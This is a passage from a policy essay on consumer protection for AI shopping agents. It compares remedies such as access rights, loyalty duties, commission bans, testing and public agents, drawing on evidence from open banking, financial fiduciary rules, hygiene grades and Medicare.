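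A person who shops through an agent may also never see disclosures such as a "Sponsored" label, which does little even for people who see it. The agent's owner may have a payment of its own to disclose, and a label on the shop's page doesn't cover that.

Under EU law, a buyer also isn't bound by an online order unless the button makes clear that pressing it means paying. The label protects people by making them pause, so it doesn't help a buyer whose agent presses the button without the buyer seeing it. American law generally holds the buyer to a purchase the agent makes. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed it.

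Rights that buyers use after a purchase carry over better to agents. EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, and since June 2026 shops that sell through a website or app have had to provide a withdrawal function there. An agent could use that function as easily as a person and would be less likely to forget the deadline. Lawmakers could also require shops to publish full prices, fees and cancellation terms in a standard format that software can read, so that agents wouldn't have to search for them.

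The EU's next chance to update these rules is the Digital Fairness Act. The European Commission held a public consultation on it from July to October 2025 and planned to present a proposal in the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so new rules are probably years away. The consultation dealt largely with tricks that work on people, such as dark patterns, addictive design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. A ban on hard-to-cancel subscriptions would help agents too, but a rule that defines a trick by its effect on human attention might not cover a page designed to fool software.

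### Comparing the remedies

The main proposals address different problems:

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Right of access | Shops that turn away a buyer's chosen agent | Agents that favour whoever pays them |
| Duty of loyalty | Steering and misuse of the buyer's secrets | Blocked agents and honest mistakes |
| Ban on commissions | The strongest reason to recommend a worse product | Owners that favour their own products |
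| Independent testing | Buyers' inability to tell good agents from bad | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Non-profit or public agents | The owner's profit motive | Who pays, and whether shops let the agent in |

None of these has a track record with AI shopping agents, so the evidence comes from older markets. The nearest case for access is British open banking. Since 2018, the largest banks have had to let approved companies read customers' accounts and start payments if the customers agree. The system had more than 10 million users by mid-2024, which shows that a right of access can work safely on a large scale, though not how much those users saved.

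The evidence for loyalty duties is better, though it comes from finance. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (2020), Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang studied variable annuities, retirement products on which insurers pay brokers commissions that can exceed 10%. In 2016, the US Department of Labor moved to make brokers put retirement savers' interests first. Sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52%, although a court struck the rule down two years later. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared states with different duties and found that stricter duties raised risk-adjusted returns by a quarter of a percentage point. However, returns and fees are easy to measure, and a court would find it much harder to decide which sofa was in a buyer's interest.

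Britain banned commissions on most investment advice at the end of 2012. A 2016 review by the Treasury and the financial regulator reported that about two thirds of retail investment products were being sold without advice, up from around 40% before the ban. The ban may not explain all of the increase, but some people would not pay an adviser's fee once they could see it. AI advice costs far less to provide, so a similar ban on commissions for shopping assistants should deter fewer people from seeking advice.

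The evidence for testing is more doubtful than its popularity suggests. Los Angeles began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and a study by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the policy with better data and found no such effect. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness would have fallen anyway. Accuracy labels did help people choose between AI systems in the experiment by Erlei, Cau and colleagues, but those labels were always correct, and companies could not tune their products to the test.

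The most encouraging evidence for public agents comes from Medicare. Its website already let older Americans compare the cost of drug insurance plans for free, but most hadn't looked. In *Comparison Friction* (2012), Jeffrey Kling and colleagues sent a random group of people a letter showing what each plan would cost them personally. In that group, 28% switched plans, compared with 17% of the others, and the letters cut people's predicted costs by an average of about $100 a year. An agent that checked every year and made the switch could save more. But Medicare publishes its plans' prices in one place, and an agent for ordinary shopping would have to get prices from shops that may not want it on their sites.
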